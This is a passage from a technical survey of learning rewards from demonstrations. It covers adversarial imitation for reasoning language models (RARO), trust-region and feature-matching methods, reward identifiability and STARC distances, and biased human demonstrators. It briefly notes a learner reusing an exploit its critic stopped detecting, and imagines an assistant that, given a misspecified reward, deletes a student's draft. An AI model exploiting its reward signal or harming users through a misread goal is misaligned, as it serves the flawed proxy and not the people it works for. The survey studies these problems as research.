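Researchers first applied adversarial imitation to small language models, before models learned to reason at length. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, adapted it to models that write out their reasoning and then answer. Their method is RARO, for "Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization". Each demonstration is a question q and an expert's answer a, without the expert's reasoning. Plain SFT would make the expert's answer as probable as possible, but for a model that first writes some reasoning z, that probability is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

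π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q)

No computer can carry out this sum, so Cai and colleagues approach the same goal through a reward. They start from the exponential rule for a learner with reference policy π_ref. Taking its logarithm gives

log π_best(a | q) = log π_ref(a | q) + r(a, q)/β − log Z(q)

The first term doesn't depend on the reward, and the rest has the same form as the log-likelihood in maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network in place of the feature totals. The reward should therefore change in the direction

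gradient = (1/β) · ( average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the learner's answers )

where ∇r is the change in the reward's parameters that raises r fastest. Strictly, the second average should use the best policy for the current reward. RARO uses the current learner, as GAIL does. It also sets β to 0.001, at which the exponential rule multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000 for every extra 0.01 of reward, so the reference policy hardly restrains the learner.

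The critic is a language model that reasons before labelling an answer as the expert's or the learner's. The reward r is the probability that it chooses "expert". Following the gradient then amounts to training the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. This raises r on expert answers and raises the probability of "learner" on the learner's answers, which lowers r there because the two probabilities add up to one. The learner gets a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer as the expert's.

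This version works less well as the learner improves. A critic that sees only a single good answer has to guess who wrote it, so the learner's reward becomes as random as a coin flip. GAIL's learner at least receives a constant reward at this stage, because its reward comes from the probability D rather than from a randomly drawn label.

RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to the same question, and the critic either picks one as the expert's or outputs a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the learner 0.6. If the critic would pick the expert's answer with probability p, its average reward for picking is p, so a tie is better for it whenever p is below 0.55. The learner then consistently receives 0.6 for an answer as good as the expert's. After about 150 training steps, the critic output ties in around 70% of comparisons.

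Removing the tie option from the smallest model lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%, and replacing the comparison with single answers lowered it to 36.9%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drop from removing ties could be chance. The training curves are better evidence that the comparison helps, since the learner's reward fluctuated much more without it.

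### Results with and without a verifier

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert demonstrations. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The table includes results from training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

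| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | DeepMath accuracy, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with reasoning the model wrote itself | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | No verifier |

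The method in the fourth row rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. RARO beat the best other method without a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. It scored 3.3 points below training with a verifier on Countdown and 8.7 points below on DeepMath. It also needed more training steps than the verifier method, and each step took 15% to 32% longer. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, RARO's critic remained useful after training. Using it to judge a knock-out tournament between 16 of the model's answers raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

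On mathematics, though, doing without a verifier is less impressive than it sounds, because the demonstrations in DeepMath are the final answers, the same information a verifier needs. A critic that sees the expert's answer can do much of its task by checking whether the learner's answer matches, and on Countdown it can do the arithmetic itself. Cai and colleagues also used validation performance to choose which version of each model to report, which on these tasks means checking answers.

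Poetry has no such shortcut, so it is the fairest test of the idea, but the evidence is thinner. It consists of 256 test prompts and one AI judge, which still preferred the original poem about three-quarters of the time. The rewards of both critic and learner also oscillated during training. The tie setting may have contributed, because a tie gave the critic a reward of only 0.5 on this task, no more than it could expect from guessing. In October 2026, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* introduced a successor that learns a continuous reward, also from reference answers alone.

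### Keeping the reward from moving too fast

Adversarial training is unstable because each network provides the other's training signal. The learner improves against a reward that will soon change, and the discriminator learns to recognise mistakes that the learner will soon stop making. In RARO, the learner could reuse an old exploit once the critic no longer detected it. Cai and colleagues addressed this by drawing half of the critic's comparisons from a store of earlier answers. Without the store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties.

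Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limited how far the reward can move instead. An adversarial method looks for the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the current learner. Theirs raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, as maximum entropy IRL does, and relies on a lower bound:

likelihood(new reward) ≥ gap(new reward) − C · ε

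The gap is the demonstrator's expected return minus the old learner's, both under the new reward and with a bonus for the learner's entropy. Here ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action, and C is a constant. The two sides are equal if the reward stays the same, so choosing the reward that maximizes the right side can't lower the likelihood, provided the learner finds the exactly optimal policy for every reward along the way.

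The guarantee is weak because C is so large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about a billion. Changing every reward by at most ε can widen the gap by at most 200ε, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. The likelihood would never fall simply because the reward would never change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the procedure can stall. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a penalty that adapts during training, and improves the policy for only a few rounds at a time. The proof covers neither change, so the case for PIRO depends on experiments.

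They gave each algorithm one demonstration of each of several simulated movement tasks:

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5,926 | 5,501 | 3,633 |
| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 3,536 |
| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 14 |
| Maximum likelihood IRL | 5,383 | 5,573 | 3,316 |
| PIRO | 5,967 | 5,955 | 3,362 |

Maximum likelihood IRL also avoids the adversarial game, but its only limit on how far the reward moves is a shrinking step size. It still achieves most of PIRO's improvement over GAIL on the first two tasks, so PIRO's limit adds less than its full lead over GAIL. GAIL's humanoid matched its demonstrator in Ho and Ermon's tests, and its poor score here may reflect the shared training budget. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

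### Matching features without a discriminator

Another way to stop the reward from chasing the learner is to fix the features in advance. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching average features, but took the features from inside a language model. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), makes a frozen copy of the model before training. The feature map φ is the copy's internal activity a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. For each prompt, the learner writes several continuations, and each one, ŷ, receives the reward

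r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the learner's other continuations)

where y is the demonstrated text. The first term rewards a continuation for resembling the demonstration. The second penalises it for resembling the learner's other attempts, so the learner can't succeed by writing the same safe text every time. Together they push the learner's average features towards the demonstrator's. The learner's attempts still affect the reward, but no second network is learning to catch it out. The disadvantage is that a frozen feature map can't learn to notice a difference it misses at the start.

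On programming questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EBFT solved 54.8% of test problems with a single answer, compared with 48.3% for SFT and 53.5% for training with a verifier. On raw code, where no verifier was available, 52.4% of EBFT's sampled answers were correct, compared with 46.7% for SFT. The gain in translation was small. EBFT is slower per update than SFT, and Jelassi and colleagues have tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with training continuations of eight tokens.

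### Do these methods get more out of the demonstrations?

In these results, a learned reward seems to extract something from the demonstrations that SFT misses. This is puzzling because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and practising on one's own output creates none. They found most support for the explanation that good answers are often easier to recognise than to produce. A simple reward is then easier to learn than a good policy, and reinforcement learning has to search only among the policies that some simple reward would favour. They studied rewards learned from people's preferences, but the argument could apply to demonstrations too.

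In RARO's case there is a plainer explanation for much of the gain. The SFT model learned to give the answer straight away, while the RARO model could reason first. Cai and colleagues varied the number of tokens allowed on Countdown:

| Tokens allowed | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| RARO | 33.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% |

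RARO does worse than SFT on the same demonstrations when the model has little room to reason. Given more room, the model tries combinations, checks them and backtracks. It learned to do this through practice, since the demonstrations only helped teach it which answers to aim for. The DeepMath comparison also favours RARO, because SFT on bare answers left the 7B model slightly worse than before training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses an SFT baseline without reasoning, so its comparisons with SFT have the same weakness.

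Comparing RARO with the baselines that also reason is a fairer test. RARO beat the better of them by 8.2 points on DeepMath and by about 20 on poetry, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its whole advantage. The baselines' failure on Countdown is weaker evidence, because the untrained model solved only 2% of the puzzles and so could write little useful reasoning for SFT to copy. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* also notes that a model learns nothing from one likelihood-based reward if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer.

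EBFT offers a cleaner comparison with SFT, since neither method adds a separate reasoning stage. Unlike SFT, EBFT trains on continuations the model generates itself, which also takes more computation per example. It predicted held-out demonstrations better than SFT did, with a loss of 0.207 against 0.289, even though SFT directly minimises this loss in training. EBFT's training included some of the SFT loss, but feature matching alone also beat SFT, at about 0.25. So SFT, as run in these experiments, left some useful information in the data unused, though better tuning might have recovered part of it.

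Two other projects use discriminators differently. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains one to separate demonstrations from a model's own responses, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the verifier and adds a discriminator to measure closeness to human demonstrations. For RARO, the most useful missing comparison is with SFT on an expert's full reasoning. DeepMath includes worked reasoning for its problems, but Cai and colleagues discarded it for every method because RARO isn't designed to use it. Their results therefore don't show whether RARO would be worth the extra computation for a developer who has such reasoning.

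## What demonstrations leave undetermined

With only ten drivers on record, the gap in reward between routes A and B was very uncertain. Recording more drivers reduces that uncertainty, but some uncertainty about a reward remains however much data the researcher collects. Even if the researcher knew the exact probability of the demonstrator taking each action in each state, many different rewards would explain those probabilities equally well.

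Suppose a town has 100 junctions with three roads out of each, so that a reward for every road consists of 300 numbers. The three probabilities at a junction add up to one, so each junction supplies only two independent facts, or 200 in total. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each junction. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what these free numbers are. If the demonstrator follows an exponential rule with a known α, every reward that fits has the form

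r(s, a) = (1/α) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and v(s) is the value of state s, or how good the demonstrator's prospects are from there. Cao and colleagues proved that v can assign any numbers to the states, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. For example, people may choose a road because it is pleasant or because it leads somewhere good, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

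An optimal demonstrator provides even less information. If a driver always takes the same road out of each junction, a reward of 1 for those roads and 0 for all others explains the driver's choices perfectly. But that reward is useless on a new map, because it only restates the policy.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The best route is the same whether a minute costs one point or ten.

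Potential shaping adds a term that depends on where a step starts and ends:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number, which can be anything, to each state. A step into a state with a high potential earns extra, and the step out of it loses that extra again. Over a trip of T steps, everything cancels except at the two ends:

change in return = γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

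If all trips from the same start end in the same place after the same number of steps, their returns change by the same amount. With no discounting, this holds even if the trips differ in length. If the process never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The function h in AIRL is a potential, which is why AIRL separates it from the reward it keeps.

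Redistribution over next states applies where an action has random outcomes. It changes the reward for each outcome but keeps the average:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′)

Suppose a road is clear half of all mornings and jammed the other half, and the driver doesn't care which. A reward of +10 for a clear road and −10 for a jam has the same average as a reward of zero for both, so it leads to the same choices. An outcome that never happens can have any reward without changing those choices.

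Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this list is complete, in that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

The behavioural model affects how much of this a researcher can detect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the three most common models. The optimal model assumes the demonstrator always takes a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model is the exponential rule used in Bayesian IRL. The maximum causal entropy model extends maximum entropy IRL to actions with random outcomes, and assumes the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

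| Change to the reward | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Undetectable | Detectable if α is known | Detectable if α is known |
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Redistribution over next states | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |

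Mistakes are therefore informative. A researcher can infer how the second-best and third-best roads compare from how often a driver takes each, but if the driver never errs, the researcher learns only which road is best. The exponential models can be used to estimate the reward's scale only because the researcher has assumed a value for α. Scale doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects how far a learner with a KL penalty moves from its reference policy.

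### When the ambiguity matters

If the learner will act in the same environment as the demonstrator, the ambiguity is mostly harmless. Skalse and Abate showed that, under either exponential model, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Under the optimal model, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies only if the demonstrator uses every best action some of the time. They can still disagree about all other policies, which matters if the learner doesn't reach the best one. These guarantees also assume unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate found that getting the model's discount factor even slightly wrong can lead to a very wrong reward.

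The trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose a driver can go from S to G directly or through M, and there is no discounting. The true reward is 0 for the road from S to M, 2 for the road from M to G and 1 for the direct road. A potential of 5 at M, and 0 elsewhere, gives a second reward:

| Reward | S to M | M to G | S to G | Total through M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
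| Altered | 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Under both rewards the route through M earns 2 and the direct road earns 1, so a driver with α = 1 goes through M 73% of the time. No number of recorded trips could show which reward is the true one. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the true reward corresponds to a value of 2 at M and the altered one to −3.

Now the road beyond M closes, so any trip to M ends there. The true reward for going to M is 0, so the direct road is better, and the driver would go to M only 27% of the time. The altered reward still gives 5 for reaching M, and predicts that the driver will go there 98% of the time. A learner that maximised the altered reward would drive to M every morning.

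The altered reward fails because the trip ends at M, before the driver loses the 5 points. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping is safe under any transition probabilities if trips never end. With γ = 0.9, for example, shaping adds 4.5 points for arriving at M and subtracts half a point for every step the driver waits there. If the driver waits forever, the discounted sum of those subtractions is also 4.5, so the two cancel. But the recorded drivers never waited at M, so a learner can't infer from their trips that it should subtract points for waiting.

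A change in the discount factor can cause the same problem even if all the roads stay open. A potential of −10 at M gives the two halves of the route rewards of −10 and 12, which still add up to 2. With γ = 0.9, the route is worth −10 + 0.9 × 12 = 0.8 under these rewards, which is worse than the direct road, although it is worth 1.8 under the true reward, which is better.

Redistribution causes problems when the probabilities of outcomes change. If a clear road earns +10 and a jam −10, a fall in jams from 50% of mornings to 40% raises the average reward from 0 to 2, although the driver has gained nothing. With rewards of +1,000 and −1,000, a fall of one percentage point would raise the average by 20. A very small change in the environment can therefore have a large effect if the learner happens to have picked a reward with such large values.

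### Measuring the distance between rewards

To say how unlucky a reward is, researchers need a measure of how far it is from the true one. Subtracting one list of rewards from the other doesn't work. Costs of one and ten points per minute look far apart but lead to the same routes, while +0.001 and −0.001 per minute look almost identical but lead to opposite ones. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison", which work in three steps:

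1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step is to pick any policy, such as choosing at random, and calculate V(s), its expected return from each state s. The standard form of the reward for an action is then the average, over the next states s′ it can lead to, of

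R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the example, a driver who chooses at random can expect 1.5 points from S under either reward. From M, the driver can expect 2 points under the true reward and −3 under the altered one. Both rewards therefore have the same standard form, 0.5 for going to M, 0 for going on to G and −0.5 for the direct road, and the distance between them is zero. After the road closes, the true reward's standard form is −0.5 for going to M and 0.5 for the direct road, while the altered reward's is 2 for going to M and −2 for the direct road. Once each is divided by its size, they are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Skalse and Abate use. The distance between two rewards therefore depends on the environment as well as on the rewards.

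A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Suppose a learner moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss in true return is then at most

U · (best true return − worst true return) · distance

where U is a constant for the environment. This covers partial improvements as well as full optimisation. There is also a lower bound, so if the distance is large, some such move does a correspondingly large amount of damage. Because of these two bounds, any other measure with both guarantees can differ from STARC only by a limited factor.

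Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, which remove shaping but not redistribution, each correlated at 0.78. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the researchers had to estimate the STARC distance by sampling. They estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, so they may be useful for comparing candidates even when the values are wrong. A bigger limitation is that the researcher needs the true reward for comparison, which is available in a simulation but not for a human demonstrator.

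Using this measure, Skalse and Abate showed that, under all three behavioural models, if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some pair of rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well are the maximum distance apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that actions affect what happens next. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, including ones with enormous potentials that no sensible algorithm would choose. It rules out a general guarantee of transfer, but a particular reward can still transfer reasonably well, as AIRL's did to the robot with two disabled legs.

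### Demonstrations from more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to observe the demonstrator in other environments too. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this approach. It distinguished ambiguity that comes only from how we write a reward down, such as its scale, from ambiguity that better experiments can remove. If the learner can choose any environments, the number it needs grows logarithmically with the number of states.

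Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are often enough. In the example, suppose the researcher has records from before and after the closure and knows that α = 1. Before the closure, 73% of drivers go through M, so that route must be worth one point more than the direct road. Afterwards, only 27% go to M, so the road from S to M alone must be worth one point less than the direct road. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a reward of 2 for the road from M to G, which rules out the altered reward. The only change the records still allow is adding the same number to the rewards for both roads out of S, which affects no choice.

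In general, the two demonstrators must share the same reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, and these must differ enough that no change in values could produce the same effect in both environments. The researcher must also know α, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. The demonstrations then determine the reward up to a constant added to every step.

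The precision of the answer also depends on how much the environments differ. Instead of a road closure, the researcher could use a second group of drivers with γ = 0.9. For them, the route through M is worth 0.8 points more than the direct road. The 0.2-point difference from the first group must be a tenth of the reward for the road from M to G, so that reward is again 2. But an error of 0.1 in either measured gap would now shift the answer by a whole point, compared with only 0.1 for the road closure.

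Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an easily checked condition for whether a set of environments determines the reward. They also described cases where the reward remains ambiguous but the data are enough to train an optimal learner for a particular new environment.

A robotics lab can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration requires a skilled operator, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the road example,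 it would switch from collecting trips on the open road to collecting some with the road closed. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that α is known. If the demonstrator's behaviour departs from the model, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the return the demonstrator loses.

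### Ruling out rewards in advance

When a second environment isn't available, a researcher can instead restrict the kinds of reward they consider. In 2021 Kim and colleagues studied tasks with a fixed deadline, where the reward for an action doesn't depend on how much time is left. Only the immediate reward affects the demonstrator's choice on the last step, while the choice on the step before also depends on the reward that follows. Comparing behaviour at different times therefore provides some of the information that a second environment would.

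Their result covers actions whose outcomes are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes. It requires the demonstrator to be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, by paths that divide their time between the states in sufficiently different ways. A town laid out like a chessboard, where every road connects a black junction to a white one, doesn't meet this requirement. Without discounting, adding a point for each step from a black junction and subtracting one for each step from a white junction changes the total reward by the same amount for all trips of the same length from the same start. Adding a single road from the starting junction back to itself would break this pattern. If the driver can also reach every other junction from there, demonstrations with a long enough deadline would determine the reward up to a constant.

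Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state, as AIRL does. Cao and colleagues found that the original statement of AIRL's conditions was imprecise about the role of actions, and gave exact conditions that also cover random outcomes. They also showed that for many policies no such reward exists, so the data can sometimes expose a false assumption. In the example, however, a reward of this kind fits the first record perfectly. If the reward depends only on the junction the driver leaves, the two roads out of S must have the same reward, and the road from M to G must then be worth 1. These rewards predict that half the drivers will go to M after the closure, but only 27% do. Using a feature map also narrows the possible rewards, and it too can exclude the true one.

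Economists often use a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward from all those that fit. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a rule to transfer a reward to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. They fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. They then estimate the reward and its consequences in the new environment together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated reward than estimating them one after the other. But the normalisation has to be right. Requiring the rewards for the roads out of each junction to average zero gives 0.5 for the road to M, 0 for the road from M to G and −0.5 for the direct road. After the closure, this reward also sends the learner to the dead end. A better rule would use something the researcher knows, such as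 an action whose reward is zero.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead picks the reward with the smallest average error across all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This is sensible when the researcher knows nothing more about the demonstrator, but the error can still be large for the demonstrator's actual reward.

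## The assumed link between reward and behaviour

Even with demonstrations from several environments, a researcher needs a behavioural model. When a driver takes the slower road, the model determines whether the researcher concludes that the driver likes that road or made a mistake. The three standard models either rule out mistakes or treat them as random noise. People's mistakes are more systematic than these models allow, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data simulated with them.

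### Mistakes with a pattern

People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, some of them choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example because no fixed discount factor γ can explain both choices. The first requires a daily γ above 0.91, and the second requires one below it. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt, can explain both. With k = 0.2, the $110 is initially worth $15.30 and the $100 is worth $14.30. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth $91.70 and the $100 is worth its full amount.

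Some people anticipate that they will change their minds. In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, one hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it. A researcher using a standard model might conclude that the second agent values the longer path for its own sake.

Attitudes to risk cause similar confusion. Suppose a road saves a driver ten minutes on half of all mornings and adds five minutes on the rest, an average saving of 2.5 minutes. A driver who weighs losses much more heavily than gains will avoid the road. A researcher who assumes the driver is indifferent to risk has to explain this by some other dislike of the road, equivalent to at least 2.5 minutes a trip.

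People also plan with false beliefs. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student clearly didn't want to miss it. But a model that explains mistakes only as random noise gives no reason to think that the student underestimated the work, rather than overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no better. A researcher who attributes the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them, and build an assistant that deletes the draft so that the student can write it again.

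Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, expressed departures like these as changes to a single equation. The Bellman update calculates how good each state is for an optimal planner, and the planner repeats it until the values settle:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

| Departure | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
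| Short-sightedness | γ is smaller, or the planner repeats the update only a few times |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + V(s′), divided by 1 + kV(s′), replaces r + γV(s′) |
| Loss aversion | log(1 + r) replaces a gain, and −c · log(1 + \|r\|) replaces a loss |
| Optimism | P is higher for good outcomes and lower for bad ones |
| Illusion of control | P is raised to a power n and rescaled, so likely outcomes seem more certain |

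For example, with n = 2 in the last row, a driver who faces a 30% chance of a jam plans as if the chance were 16%.

### The rationality coefficient

The simplest part of the behavioural model is the rationality coefficient α, which researchers often set to 1 without checking. For the 100 drivers who split 70, 20 and 10 between routes A, B and C, α = 1 gives rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. With α = 2, the same choices give rewards half as large: 0.97, 0.35 and 0.

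Suppose a learner follows the exponential rule with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each route equally often. With the first set of rewards, it reproduces the drivers' shares. With the second, it takes A on 52% of trips, B on 28% and C on 20%, so the drivers' record influences it half as strongly, as if β had doubled. The designer could correct this by halving β, since only the product of α and β affects the result.

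Skalse and Abate proved in their 2023 paper that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the data are unlimited, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly even if the researcher assumes the wrong α. This holds only if the inferred reward can be scaled up or down to compensate. If the researcher chooses from a fixed list of rewards, a wrong α can change which one fits the demonstrations best.

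Suppose the researcher considers two candidate rewards equally likely. Under the true reward the back road is better by five points, and under the false one the motorway is better by one. A driver with α = 0.28 takes the back road on eight mornings out of ten.

| Assumed α | Odds after ten mornings |
|---|---|
| 0.028 | 1.6 to 1 for the true reward |
| 0.28 | 18 to 1 for the true reward |
| 2.8 | 150 to 1 for the false reward |

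The researcher stays unsure if α is set ten times too low, but becomes confident of the wrong answer if it is set ten times too high. At α = 2.8, two mistakes that each lose five points are so improbable that eight mistakes that each lose one point explain the behaviour better.

Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a person chooses an option worth d points less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−αd), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed α rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any α. A low estimate is therefore fairly safe with either kind of person, and Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers who can't measure α to underestimate it rather than overestimate it.

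This advice needs care when the scale of the reward isn't fixed. An α that is too low then makes the inferred rewards too large, and a learner with a fixed β acts on them too strongly. The problem didn't arise in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, where the learner chose among 1,000 fixed rewards and maximised their probability-weighted average.

They also tried measuring α, by asking people to act on a reward that the researcher already knew. In simulated grid worlds with very noisy demonstrators, using the measured α worked nearly as well as using the true α, and much better than assuming α = 1. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, although a single number can't describe short-sightedness. It didn't help when they were optimistic. In a study with seven volunteers, who gave demonstrations using slippery controls, rewards inferred with a measured α were again better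 than those inferred with α = 1. Calibrating α this way would be difficult outside an experiment, because it is hard to make someone want a particular thing.

The value of α also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Demonstrations are the most informative feedback from a reliable person, but Ghosal and colleagues found that a robot should instead show an unreliable person two recorded runs and ask which is better. The person can do many uninformative things in a demonstration, whereas a comparison limits them to two options, which the robot can choose carefully. Underestimating α is less safe here, because a robot that assumed too little reliability in comparisons asked for the wrong feedback and learned worse rewards.

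### The right and the wrong model of irrationality

Chan and colleagues found that irrational demonstrators are often easier to learn from than rational ones, if the researcher knows exactly how they are irrational. They simulated demonstrators in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give the true reward. For every type of bias except loss aversion, some degree of the bias made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did.

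In one driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing about the reward. A driver who plans three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road. Watching this driver reduces the observer's uncertainty from four equally likely rewards to the equivalent of about two. As with noise, the mistakes are informative because they depend on what the driver wants.

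The harm from using the wrong model can outweigh this effect. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with α = 10, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that some of the harm may come from the high α, because the score Chan and colleagues used heavily penalises confident errors.

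An inexact model of the demonstrator's bias can still help. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Assuming a low discount factor even worked better than the Boltzmann model when the demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. All these demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers had chosen. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

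### When small errors stay small

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so researchers need to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the model leave the ranking of policies unchanged, or at least the set of best policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
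|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong α | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong weight on unpredictability | Wrong weight, and others that are hard to describe simply |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust of the three. A driver whose mistakes follow an unusual pattern still reveals the best road, as long as the driver takes it more often than any other. A short-sighted driver may usually take the wrong road, in which case this guarantee doesn't apply. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead.

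This test counts even a tiny error in the reward as a failure, so Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced it with a distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A model tolerates an error if every reward that fits the demonstrations under that error is within a distance ε of the true reward, usually a STARC distance. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can still lead to very large errors in the reward.

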